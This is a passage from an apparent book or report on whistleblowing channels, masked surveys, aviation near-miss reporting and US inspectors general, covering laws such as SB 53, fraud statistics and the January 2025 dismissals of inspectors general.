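Suppose the clerk works in a team of five. A supplier nobody has met sends an invoice for $9,000 every month, and the same manager always approves it. The clerk reports this through an online form, which an outside firm often runs so that the employer can't trace the sender. Phone lines have become less common. In *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey of fraud cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 46% of the tips that came through formal channels used a web form, 34% used email and 23% used the telephone.

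The system gives the clerk a case number and a password, which the clerk can use to log in later and answer the investigators' questions anonymously. A claim like "someone in accounts is crooked" is too vague to investigate, so the investigators can ask for details such as a supplier's name and invoice dates.

A compliance officer reads the report, makes sure that nobody accused in it can see it, and decides who should handle it. This report concerns the accounts, so the officer sends it to internal auditors or lawyers and may also tell the chair of the audit committee, the group of independent directors who oversee the company's financial reporting. A complaint about shift swaps would go to human resources.

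The auditors begin with records they can read without alerting anyone. They check when the supplier first appeared, who added it to the system and whether its bank account matches an employee's. They leave interviews until late, because after the first one the whole department knows that something is going on. At the end they classify the allegation as confirmed, unfounded or impossible to settle. The compliance officer then tells the clerk what happened, as far as privacy allows, and includes the case in a regular summary for the audit committee.

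That summary can be shortened and sweetened like any other report to the top, and most cases stop below the board. According to ACFE, management learned of the fraud after its discovery in 64% of cases, the board in 25% and an independent audit committee in 13%. Directors don't need to hear about every minor theft, but they could check the summary against a few complete case files chosen at random each quarter.

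### What the law requires

In the United States, the duty to have such a line dates from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. Section 301 requires a listed company's audit committee to set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing. Employees must be able to raise such concerns confidentially and anonymously. The section sets no deadlines and doesn't require anyone to reply to the employee.

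The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 reaches many more organisations. *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms*, from the anti-corruption research centre U4, describes the basic rule that public and private bodies with 50 or more staff must have an internal channel. These bodies must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within the next three months. The directive protects the reporter's identity but lets each country decide whether organisations have to accept anonymous reports. Countries had until December 2021 to put it into law, and many were late. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million for the delay.

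California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires some developers of the most powerful AI models to have an anonymous internal reporting process. The requirement covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 301 | EU directive | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
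| Who must have a line | Companies listed in the US | Organisations with 50 or more staff | Large developers of frontier AI models |
| What reports can cover | Accounting and auditing | Breaches of EU law in listed fields | Serious danger to the public from catastrophic risk, or breaches of the act's own safety rules |
| Must it take anonymous reports? | Yes, from employees | Each country decides | Yes, from covered employees |
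| Reply to the reporter | None required | Within seven days, then feedback within three months | An update every month |
| Who hears about reports | The audit committee runs the procedure | An impartial person or department | Officers and directors, at least every quarter |

SB 53 bars accused officers and directors from receiving the quarterly report, but has no similar rule for accused managers below them. The act's civil penalty of up to $1 million applies to violations such as failing to publish a safety framework or report an incident, but not to failing to run the anonymous process. Employees can sue over breaches of the whistleblower rules.

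Only a "covered employee", someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, has a right to use the process. An engineer on another team who finds a problem does not. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blamed late amendments for narrowing the protection, and an analysis for the California Legislature lists the removal of contractors among the changes. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, so "illusion" is too strong. But that law mostly protects people who report a breach of the law, and a dangerous model may not violate any law.

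According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), OpenAI was the only publicly known large frontier developer in January 2026. The number has almost certainly grown since. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says California's law inspired them. SB 53 could still lose force, because federal law overrides it where the two conflict. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), the US Justice Department has a task force that targets California's AI laws, among others. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed, which should give outsiders their first numbers on those reports.

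### How many frauds come to light this way

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collected 2,402 cases that its members had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips first exposed 43% of the frauds, and internal audit, the next most common method, exposed 15%. Employees provided 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. Another 14% came from people who stayed anonymous, so investigators know who most of the people reporting fraud are.

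Not all of these tips came through a reporting line. Many people told someone in the organisation instead, and 32% of this group used the ordinary chain of command by going to their direct supervisor. The 43% therefore measures how much insiders and customers know, and overstates what the lines contribute. The lines may matter most when the culprit is senior, because an employee cannot easily report an executive to a supervisor who works for that executive. These frauds are also larger, with a median cost of $475,000 for those by owners and executives, compared with $50,000 for those by ordinary employees.

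Organisations with a formal reporting channel lost a median of $100,000 per fraud, and the typical fraud lasted 11 months before discovery. Without one, the median loss was $150,000 and the typical fraud lasted 17 months. The channel may not account for the whole difference, because organisations that have one probably also have more auditors and better accounts.

The sample also contains only frauds that somebody discovered. Suppose two identical companies each suffer five frauds, costing $40,000, $100,000, $100,000, $150,000 and $200,000. The company without a line discovers only the two largest and one of the $100,000 frauds, so its median loss is $150,000. The company with a line discovers all five, so its median loss is $100,000. The line has lowered the median without reducing any loss, and the comparison leaves out its real benefit, the two extra discoveries.

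### Are more reports a good sign?

A doubling of reports in a year does not necessarily mean that a company is getting worse. The best evidence comes from *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), in which Stubben and Welch analysed nearly two million internal reports from over 1,000 listed American companies. Companies whose employees used the system more had fewer government fines and lawsuits, paid less in them, and were typically more profitable. In *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), the two researchers read a large number of reports as a sign that management is trying to deal with problems early.

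That is plausible, but the same pattern could arise if reporting lines did nothing. For example, well-run companies might get two reports per hundred employees and one lawsuit a year, while badly run ones get one report and two lawsuits, only because their managers behave differently. Companies with busy lines would then face half as many lawsuits, but opening a line at a badly run company wouldn't prevent any. Stubben and Welch found such differences. Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower hotlines a clear return on investment* quotes them as saying that companies with weaker governance and internal controls, or signs of manipulated earnings, used their systems less. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, but managers' honesty is hard to measure.

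Even so, a company with few reports may still have many problems, just as a plant with few cord pulls may still have many faults. NAVEX Global sells reporting systems and supplied the researchers' data. An article on its site (2018) says that many executive teams told the researchers their goal was to have no reports. A company can achieve that by not telling anyone about the line. The article also cites a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

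### Working out who spoke

An anonymous line keeps the reporter's name out of the report, but the details can still help a manager guess who sent it, as they can after a skip-level meeting. If only two of the manager's five subordinates handle supplier invoices, and one of them asked about the supplier in the report last week, the manager will feel sure who the reporter is. The group that can use SB 53's anonymous process is small by design, and a report about one safety test might point to the three people who ran it.

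The investigation also exposes the clerk. If auditors only look at a department after a complaint, their arrival proves that somebody complained. A manager can exploit this by warning the two invoice clerks that both will regret it if auditors ever turn up. If the threat works, neither clerk complains and the manager never has to carry it out.

Employees have some reason to believe such threats. In a survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit, 79% of US employees who had reported misconduct in 2020 said they suffered retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. Behaviour rarely changes that fast, so part of the rise probably comes from the survey itself or from an unusual year. People may also mistake an ordinary bad appraisal for revenge. Still, even a 44% rate would make most employees hesitate to report misconduct.

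The law is meant to deter retaliation. Under SB 53, an employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the bad treatment. The developer then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Sarbanes-Oxley uses a similar test, and in 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Murray v. UBS* that the employee needn't prove that the employer meant to retaliate. These rules help someone who has lost a job, but they do little for a clerk who gets the worst shifts for two years.

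### Recording false reports on purpose

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) proposes a way to weaken the threat itself. The leader should act on complaints but also sometimes act when nobody has complained, so that the arrival of auditors no longer proves that anyone spoke. A manager who punishes the clerks every time auditors arrive will often punish people who kept quiet. This makes the threat more burdensome to carry out and gives the clerks less reason to stay silent.

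The simplest version is a survey that masks its answers. Every employee answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a supervisor has threatened them. The system keeps every yes and changes a random 20% of the no answers to yes. If 6% of employees truly report a problem, the system records a yes for those 6% and for 20% of the other 94%, which adds up to 24.8% of employees. Only about 24% of the recorded yes answers are real (6 ÷ 24.8), so an employee whose answer leaks can truthfully say that most recorded yes answers are random.

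The leader can still recover the true rate, because the leader knows how much noise the system added. If *m* is the masking rate, the true rate is

(flagged share − *m*) ÷ (1 − *m*) = (0.248 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80 = 0.06.

This gives exactly 6% only if the system flags exactly the expected number of people. In a company of 1,000, if the system decides at random, separately for each no answer, whether to record it as a yes, the estimate will typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points, which is large relative to 6%. If the system instead chooses exactly 200 of the 1,000 employees in advance and records a yes for them whatever they answer, the typical error falls to about 0.4 points. This protects employees slightly less, because a manager who learned how many flags the system had added to a team's results could subtract them.

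Masking helps most in small teams, where ordinary anonymity is weakest. Even if all five of the finance manager's subordinates answer no, there is a 67% chance that the system flags at least one. But masking only works if the leader asks everybody, because it turns some "no" answers into reports, and a hotline doesn't collect "no" answers. The nearest equivalent for a hotline is to send auditors to some departments at random.

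An older technique leaves the randomising to the employee, who secretly rolls a die and answers yes if it shows a one or a two, whatever the truth. A frightened employee can ignore the die and say no. Once enough people do that, nearly every yes is genuine and answering yes is dangerous again. Chassang and Zehnder argue in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (2024) that where people fear retaliation, this technique is strategically the same as asking directly. In an earlier version (2019), they report that automatic masking kept improving the answers even after people had time to adapt to it.

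The protection limits what the leader can do with a flag, because nobody should dismiss a manager on evidence that is wrong three times in four. A masked flag can justify a training course, a closer look at the accounts or an unannounced visit, though managers nobody has accused will also face these measures. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's 2014 working paper, *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, suggests starting with light enforcement so that people begin to complain, then increasing it without making an inspection reveal more about whether someone complained.

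For example, a company could inspect 20% of the departments with a complaint and 5% of those without, and later double both rates to 40% and 10%. If half of all departments have a complaint, then 80% of the inspected ones do in both periods, so a manager learns no more from an inspection about whether anyone complained. The employees' risk in speaking up hasn't changed much either. A fall in complaints after the company doubles its inspections is therefore some evidence that managers are behaving better.

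### Masked answers in two Bangladeshi factories

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested masking at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh whose senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated workers. Female interviewers phoned workers from two factories outside working hours and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. They reached 2,245 workers, 63% of those they tried. The study randomly assigned these workers to answer directly or with masking. In the masked group, the interviewer explained that the system would record at least one in five answers as a yes.

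| Share of workers reporting | Asked directly | With masking, after removing the noise | Directly asked workers who had also told the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 8.7% | 13.5% | 3.7% |
| Physical harassment | 1.9% | 5.7% | 1.0% |
| Sexual harassment | 2.8% | 7.7% | 1.9% |

After adjustment for differences between the groups, masking raised reports of each kind by four to five percentage points. Based on the last column, the company would have learned through its own channels of roughly a quarter of the threats and sexual harassment that workers were willing to report with masking, and about a sixth of the physical harassment.

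Two other measures had no reliable effect. In some calls the interviewer first chatted about family and hobbies to build trust, and in others did not ask for the worker's team or supervisor. There were signs that these steps helped when combined with masking. The chat may have made men more wary, perhaps because a woman they didn't know was asking personal questions.

The workers averaged under seven years of schooling, so some might have misunderstood the masking and answered yes by mistake. About 9% got at least one of two test questions wrong. When the researchers changed all of those workers' answers on harassment to no, the increases were still nearly four points. The interviewers also asked everyone, without masking, whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. Both groups answered yes about equally often, so the masked group wasn't just more willing to talk in general.

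Nobody checked whether the harassment had happened, and the researchers assumed that workers did not make it up. That is a fair assumption for a confidential phone survey in a place where reporting harassment brings shame on the person reporting it. It would be less safe if answering yes could keep a disliked supervisor from being promoted.

The results also gave the company information that would be hard to get from a hotline. At least one worker reported threats in 72% of teams and sexual harassment in 40%, so dismissing every guilty supervisor was not practical. Of the teams where one worker reported sexual harassment, only 8% had a second who did, so a company that acts only after two accusations would miss most cases. The true share of teams with a second victim is probably higher, because the estimate uses about seven workers per team and every team had at least 15.

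Masking also prevented the company from helping individual workers, since it couldn't tell which reports were real. A worker who wanted the harassment to stop still had to use an ordinary channel. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, 2026) registered a larger trial of 5,377 workers in Bangladesh to compare higher and lower masking rates and learn which methods workers prefer.

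### False and untestable claims

Anonymous reports seem to be confirmed moderately less often than named ones. NAVEX's yearly figures for companies that use its systems have shown roughly a third of anonymous reports confirmed on investigation, against roughly half of named ones. Managers often object that anonymous reporters will lie. Employees can use a line to settle scores, and in Mechtenberg and colleagues' laboratory experiment, people made more false reports as well as more true ones when protection was easier to get. But if malice were the main reason people stayed anonymous, the gap in confirmation rates would probably be much wider.

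Investigators fail to confirm a report when it is false, but also when it is vague, when the records are gone or when they can't ask a follow-up question, so even that gap doesn't measure lying. Named reporters are easier to question, and people may sign their names more readily when they have proof. Second-hand reports may also deserve more trust than investigators tend to give them. In NAVEX Global's *The value of whistleblowing and hotline reporting*, Welch says the company's data showed second-hand reports were more credible than people used to think. That could be because a colleague who overhears something has less at stake than the victim.

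Companies can allow anonymous reports and still reduce the harm from false ones by asking for checkable details, keeping the two-way mailbox open and examining records before anyone confronts the accused. The supplier's bank account will settle the clerk's allegation, whether the clerk acted out of duty or spite. Allegations about what was said in a closed room are much harder, because the leader has to decide how much weight to give an accusation that nobody can test.

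Harsh penalties can make accusations against a boss less informative. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, model a boss who may abuse several subordinates and faces a punishment that is large compared with what the boss gains from the abuse. The boss then has a reason not to abuse more than one of them, because several true accusations would lead to punishment. A victim therefore can't expect colleagues to have been abused too, but is safer reporting only if others also report. Each person's decision to report then depends heavily on guesses about what the others will do, and less on what happened. In the model, a lighter punishment can reduce abuse because it makes the reports more credible.

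This is in tension with Krügel and Uhl's finding that a line without real penalties may backfire. Both can hold if the penalty is certain enough to matter but not so severe that one accusation decides a career. Krügel and Uhl also point out that evidence from real organisations is rare, so nobody knows which penalties would meet both conditions in an actual company.

### Near misses in exchange for immunity

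Sometimes the person who knows about a mistake is the one who made it. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had nearly done the same thing six weeks earlier after misreading the same kind of instruction. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed.

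The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, invited pilots to report their near misses, but few wanted to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million. The FAA pays for the system but doesn't see who reported.

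A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can report it to NASA, giving a name and phone number. Analysts read the report and can call the pilot with questions. They then remove the identifying details and send the pilot a dated slip as proof of the report. If the report describes a hazard, such as two airports with confusingly similar radio beacons, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. NASA also adds the report to a database that anyone can search.

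In return, the FAA will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence for the mistake, though it can still record a violation. The pilot must have reported within ten days, must not have acted deliberately and must not have been found in violation in the previous five years. The offer excludes accidents and crimes.

These reports are confidential rather than anonymous, so an analyst can ask the reporter what the altimeter showed before removing the name. This solves much of the problem of untestable claims. Reporters must trust the recipient, and NASA has kept its promise of confidentiality for decades. A compliance department that works for the accused manager's boss starts with much less credibility.

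NASA warns that the number of reports doesn't show how often something happens. Pilots choose whether to report, and one who thinks air traffic control noticed a mistake has more reason to do so. Reports about one runway could therefore rise because the runway is dangerous or because a controller there is watchful. The reports are more useful for learning that a hazard exists and how a competent crew ran into it.

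The immunity works because most of these mistakes are honest and because the FAA values the next crew's safety more than a fine. A factory could make the same offer to a welder who admits skipping an inspection, but hardly to the finance manager who invented a supplier.

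## Inspectors general

Detecting a fake supplier takes an investigator, and most large American government agencies have their own staff of investigators under an inspector general.

### From Valley Forge to Watergate

The American office began in the army in December 1777, during the war of independence, when Congress made Thomas Conway inspector general. He was to report to the Board of War, which answered to Congress, instead of to George Washington, the commander-in-chief. Washington received him coldly, and Conway resigned within months. His successor, the Prussian officer Baron von Steuben, worked for Washington. Von Steuben drilled the troops at Valley Forge and had inspectors count men, muskets and kit in each regiment. By his own account, the army had been losing thousands of muskets a year, and a later inspection found only three missing.

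An inspector of this kind is similar to Napoleon's aides or Montgomery's liaison officers, because the commander chooses what the inspector looks at and is the only one who hears the answer. After the Watergate scandal, Congress created a civilian version through the Inspector General Act of 1978, which set up inspectors in 12 federal agencies and had each report both to the head of the agency and to Congress. There are now more than 70 of these inspectors. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes them as nonpartisan officials meant to prevent and detect waste, fraud and abuse. Reporting to Congress had made Conway's position impossible, and it still causes much of the trouble that inspectors have with presidents.

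### What the Act gives an inspector

Inspectors first need the agency's records, because managers who could choose which files to hand over could filter the facts as thoroughly as they do in ordinary reports. The 1978 Act granted access to all records, but agencies still found reasons to refuse, and in 2014, 47 inspectors general complained to Congress that this was obstructing their work. In response, Congress passed a law in 2016 that entitles them to full and prompt access, with a few listed exceptions. Inspectors can also demand documents from outsiders such as contractors. Most can't force a person to testify, however, so a manager who resigns can usually decline to answer questions.

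Inspectors general hire their own staff. About 13,800 people worked for them in the 2025 financial year, on a combined budget of roughly $3.9 billion, according to the *Annual Report to the President and Congress* from CIGIE, the inspectors' own council. But 22 of the offices have no budget line of their own, so they depend on money from the agency they inspect.

The head of an agency supervises the inspector only in general terms and can't normally stop an audit. In a few departments, such as Defense, the secretary can block one for reasons such as national security, but has to tell Congress. The inspector can't run a programme or order changes to it. An inspector who finds that a payment system lets any clerk alter a supplier's bank details can only recommend a fix.

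Twice a year the inspector reports on the office's main findings and on recommendations that the agency hasn't carried out. The head of the agency must send the report to Congress within 30 days, and can attach comments but can't edit it. Downs had suggested this sort of remedy for distortion, a message that nobody along the way can reword. For a particularly serious problem the inspector can write an urgent letter, which the agency's head must forward within seven days. Inspectors very rarely send one. The threat probably matters more, since an official who knows that Congress could read about the bank details within days has a good reason to fix them quickly.

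Employees can bring complaints through a hotline, and the inspector may not reveal their names without consent unless the investigation makes it unavoidable.

In the 1978 debate, Senator Thomas Eagleton called independence the most important characteristic of an inspector general, but the Act lets the President dismiss presidentially appointed inspectors general for any reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2024) traces how Congress has made dismissal politically harder. Since 2008 the President has had to give Congress 30 days' notice, and since 2022 the notice has had to include a "substantive rationale". The Act doesn't list acceptable reasons, so the rule only gives Congress a month to object.

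### Checking before reporting

Most bypasses described so far deliver raw material for the leader to judge, but an inspector general's staff check it first. In the 2025 financial year, inspector general offices processed 825,027 hotline complaints, about 60 for every employee, closed 15,916 investigations and issued 1,999 reports on audits, inspections and evaluations. Not all of the reports come from complaints, because many audits begin with a plan, but the figures show how much material the offices sort through for a secretary.

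Suppose a clerk reports that a grant programme is paying for work nobody did. The inspector's staff look up the payments, visit the site and interview the people who signed for the work. Under government auditing standards, auditors also ask the responsible officials for their views before they finish a report. This lets the bypassed manager point out, for example, that the work was done under another contract. Hotline complaints and skip-level conversations often lack that context.

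Inspectors' checks take time. The inspector who covers the tax service found about $55.6 million in possibly fraudulent refund cheques, issued between January 2023 and July 2024 because employees hadn't followed the procedures for verifying callers' identities. The report came out in August 2025, 13 months after the last of those cheques. A team leader at Toyota responds to the andon cord within a minute, but can't use that quick check to find out whether someone has been lying on a form for a year and a half.

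Inspectors also miss things. In one case that CIGIE lists among the year's achievements, an official at the US Agency for International Development had taken bribes for a decade, in a scheme covering contracts worth more than $550 million. In another, the inspector at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, opened a special inquiry into sexual harassment after newspapers had reported the allegations. Employees had evidently found it easier to be heard by journalists. The inquiry was thorough, and none of the five senior officials it examined still works there.

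Allegations against inspectors general themselves go to a committee of their own council. The committee received 4,178 communications in the 2025 financial year. After removing duplicates, unreliable claims and matters outside its authority, it had 119 cases, and it completed four investigations. Four may be the right number, since people who lose an argument with an inspector often complain, but outsiders cannot easily tell.

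### One complaint, step by step

The complaint whose path is best documented went through the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, whose office comes under a separate law. On 25 July 2019 President Trump spoke by phone to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. An intelligence officer who believed Trump had used the call to seek help in the 2020 election wrote a complaint. The law let intelligence employees take an "urgent concern" to Congress, but only through the inspector general.

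| Step | What the law provided in 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The employee complains | The employee gives the complaint to the inspector general | 12 August: the officer filed it with Michael Atkinson |
| The inspector checks it | 14 days to decide whether it appears credible, then pass it to the Director of National Intelligence | 26 August: Atkinson found it credible and urgent and sent it to the acting director, Joseph Maguire |
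| The director forwards it | Seven days to send it to the intelligence committees of Congress, with any comments | 2 September: the deadline passed and Maguire had not sent it |
| Congress hears | The committees receive the complaint itself | 9 September: Atkinson told them that a complaint existed, but not what was in it |
| Congress reads it | No later than 21 days after the employee complains | 25 September: the committees received it, 44 days after the officer had filed it |

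Atkinson vetted the complaint in the time allowed. The officer hadn't heard the call and relied mostly on colleagues' accounts, and Atkinson noted signs that the officer might be politically biased. He concluded that neither point made the complaint less credible, because his office had found other information that supported it. The White House's record of the call, released on 25 September, confirmed the central claim that Trump had asked Zelensky to look into Joe Biden, a likely election opponent.

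The complaint stalled with Maguire, who worked for the President it accused. Maguire asked White House lawyers and the Justice Department what to do. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions executive agencies treat as binding, answered that a president's diplomatic call was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority, so the complaint was not an "urgent concern" and the seven-day rule did not apply. The opinion was a defensible reading of a narrow definition, and Maguire told Congress that he also had to protect the President's right to confidential conversations. But it let lawyers who worked for the President settle a question that the inspector had already answered, and the inspectors' council wrote to the Justice Department to object.

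If the inspector general did not find a complaint credible, the law let the employee take it directly to the committees, after getting instructions from the director on how to do so securely. The law provided no clear remedy if the director refused to forward a complaint. Congress learned of the complaint to Atkinson only because he told the committees that it existed, and they used a subpoena and public pressure to get its contents.

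The House of Representatives impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him. In April 2020 Trump told Congress that he was removing Atkinson because he no longer had full confidence in him. Congress had the 30 days' notice in which to object, but Atkinson went on leave at once. In 2022 Congress changed the law to require detailed reasons for a removal, and the same notice when a president puts an inspector on leave.

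### Savings found and savings made

Inspectors general publish an impressive total every year. For 2025 CIGIE reported potential savings of about $65.6 billion, or $17 for every dollar the offices cost. The word "potential" matters a great deal. The total has three parts:

- $22.9 billion that agencies could put to better use by following recommendations;
- $22.1 billion in questioned costs, meaning spending that auditors think broke a rule or lacked proper records;
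- $20.6 billion from investigations, which is what courts ordered people to pay plus what they repaid voluntarily.

Questioned costs are often not waste. The Agriculture Department's inspector general classed $548 million from a program to help farm and food workers as unsupported, because the department couldn't show how it had made sure that 15 grantees used the money properly. Some grantees may well have spent it properly but kept poor records. The government also may not collect all the money that courts order people to repay. A man in Nevada spent millions in pandemic loans on gambling in Las Vegas, cars and houses. The court ordered him to repay more than $11 million, which he probably doesn't have.

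Counting only the investigative money lowers the return from $17 to about $5 per dollar, or about $3 without cases that inspectors worked on together. The true return could be higher, because these figures leave out recommendations that agencies carried out and fraud that people didn't attempt for fear of being caught. It can't be calculated from CIGIE's tables, which list what inspectors recommended and what courts ordered but not what agencies saved.

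The gap between the savings inspectors general identify and the money the government recovers is clearly large. CIGIE's *Inspectors General Focus on Government Efficiency* (2025) lists $693 billion in potential savings over a decade and more than 13,000 recommendations that agencies had yet to implement. It highlights seven reports with about $62 billion at stake, including $45.6 billion in pandemic unemployment money that may have gone to fraudsters. Most of that $45.6 billion has presumably been spent. There is a similar gap at the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* lists more than $274 million in financial recommendations over six months of 2025 and, separately, $40.3 million in money recovered. The two sums come partly from different cases, so they can't be used to calculate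 a recovery rate.

The 13,000 figure doesn't show how often agencies fail to act on recommendations, because it leaves out the ones they have completed. If each of the year's 1,999 reports made four recommendations, 13,000 would be about 20 months' worth, an unsurprising backlog for changes that may need new software or rules. A completion rate is available for some recommendations from the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress from the outside. According to FedScoop, agencies have implemented about 77% of its recommendations on duplication and saving money since 2011. The rate for inspectors general might be higher or lower.

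A high rate alone wouldn't prove much, because auditors can raise it by asking for less. After the report on refund cheques, the tax service gave its staff extra training and sent them alerts. The Saudi hospital's safety department would have rated those as weak actions, since they depend on employees remembering a procedure they had already failed to follow.

Paul Light, a political scientist and author of the standard academic study, *Monitoring Government* (1993), thought that the yearly totals had distorted the job. Convictions and dollars are quick to produce and easy for Congress to take credit for. Light argued that inspectors therefore concentrated on catching people who broke rules, and neglected the slower work of asking whether an agency had enough capable staff or a programme that was hard to cheat. He found little sign that government had become more accountable as a result.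 His evidence is more than thirty years old, and inspectors have since evaluated whole programmes much more often, as in a recent set of audits of how well housing bodies guard against fraud. But dollars and convictions still make up most of the council's statistics.

Those statistics also vary too much from year to year to measure inspectors' performance. The value of funds to be put to better use was $14.6 billion in 2019, $74.6 billion in 2023 and $22.9 billion in 2025. A few very large findings, such as those on pandemic spending, can dominate a year's total.

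### The dismissals of January 2025

An inspector general is most useful to a leader who wants to know what subordinates are hiding. The office is much weaker when the leader is hiding something, because the leader can dismiss the inspector.

On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without giving Congress notice or detailed reasons. Eight of them sued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the case, *Storch v. Hegseth*, describes a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", after which agencies cut off the inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings.

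In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law by dismissing the inspectors general, but she refused to reinstate them. Reinstatement would have achieved very little, since Trump could have given Congress notice and dismissed them again 30 days later. Reyes put off deciding whether they were owed back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled on a related case.

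The ruling exposed a weakness in the law. If a president removes an inspector without following the required steps, the only practical consequence may be that the government owes unpaid salary. If a court eventually limits that salary to the 30 days' notice each inspector should have had, skipping the notice will have cost the government at most 17 months' pay in total, which is too little to deter a president.

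The White House called the inspectors "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). It gave Congress no evidence about any individual, and Reyes praised the records of all eight who sued. The administration's constitutional argument is much better. Voters elect a president to run the executive branch, and inspectors work in that branch, investigate its officials and help to prosecute people. If the President can't remove them, nobody the voters chose is accountable for what they do. On this view, requiring the President to wait 30 days and write a justification unlawfully limits presidential power. Eric Soskin, formerly the Transportation Department's inspector general, filed a brief supporting the government.

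Critics answer that inspectors can't carry out policy or overrule anyone, so a president who dislikes their findings can ignore them. They also argue that inspectors who can lose their jobs overnight for an embarrassing report will write fewer such reports. Greenblatt (2025), in *District Court Ruling on Dismissal of IGs*, called the dismissals "deeply troubling". He had been the Interior Department's inspector and was one of the 17 dismissed, so he has a personal interest, but the argument about incentives doesn't depend on who makes it. This effect would also be hard to detect, because an inspector who drops an inquiry leaves no report.

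The figures for the 2025 financial year don't show whether the dismissals weakened oversight. Potential savings fell from about $71 billion in 2024 to $65.6 billion in 2025, well within the usual variation, while successful prosecutions rose from 3,675 to 3,957. But most of that work began before January 2025, and the career staff stayed when the inspectors general left. Any effect would appear first in which investigations the offices chose to open.

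When an inspector general leaves, the deputy normally takes over. The President can choose someone else, but under the 2022 law only from among senior staff of inspectors' offices or other Senate-confirmed inspectors. By September 2025 Trump had used this power to replace three acting inspectors. One was René Rocque at the Education Department, who had notified Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation into the effects of staff cuts. Nobody has shown that Rocque was replaced for this, but other acting inspectors will have noticed. The Senate also confirmed Cheryl Mason as inspector for the Department of Veterans Affairs, although she had been a senior adviser to the secretary she would now inspect. Her appointment was lawful, and a former adviser may know where to look for problems, but employees thinking of reporting the secretary may prefer to say nothing.

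### Money

A government can weaken an inspector general without dismissing anyone. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a think tank critical of the Trump administration, said in November that 28 offices lacked a Senate-confirmed head. It also said the administration had illegally cut off money for the inspectors' council, and that this had closed whistleblower portals. The council was operating in February 2026, when it published its annual report.

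Other decisions went the opposite way. The President's 2026 budget request included separate funding for seven of the 22 offices that lacked it. In July 2025 Trump also signed a law that gave $88 million to the inspectors' committee on pandemic spending and extended its life to 2034. The committee mostly looks for fraud by people outside the government, such as those who used stolen identities to get loans. Presidents have more reason to fund that work than investigations of their own appointees, which is why inspectors want Congress to give each office a fixed budget line.

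### What the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling changes

The case that Reyes was waiting for concerned the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates business. By law, a president could remove its commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled by six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that officers who use the President's power must be removable at will, because otherwise the public can't hold the President responsible for what they do. It added that agencies free of the President tend to become subservient to Congress. That worry fits inspectors general quite well, since they report to Congress by law.

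The ruling doesn't mean that the notice rule is void. Inspectors never had the protection that the commissioners lost, and a president can still dismiss one for any reason after waiting 30 days and explaining why. The 1926 precedent that the majority relied on heavily struck down a law requiring the Senate's consent to dismiss a postmaster. Notice is much milder than consent, because it doesn't let Congress block a removal. But an officer whom the President must keep for another month is not quite removable at will, and a court that took the majority's language literally could strike down the waiting period.

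The ruling matters more for reforms that Congress might have tried. *Congress’s Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* (Garvey, 2021), a legal analysis written for Congress, concluded that lawmakers could probably let presidents remove most inspectors only for good cause, but warned that the case law was still changing. It has since moved a long way against such limits. Supporters of the limits could still argue that inspectors are "inferior officers", who work under an agency head and make no policy. The Court has allowed Congress to protect some such officers, and *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the majority did not explicitly address them.

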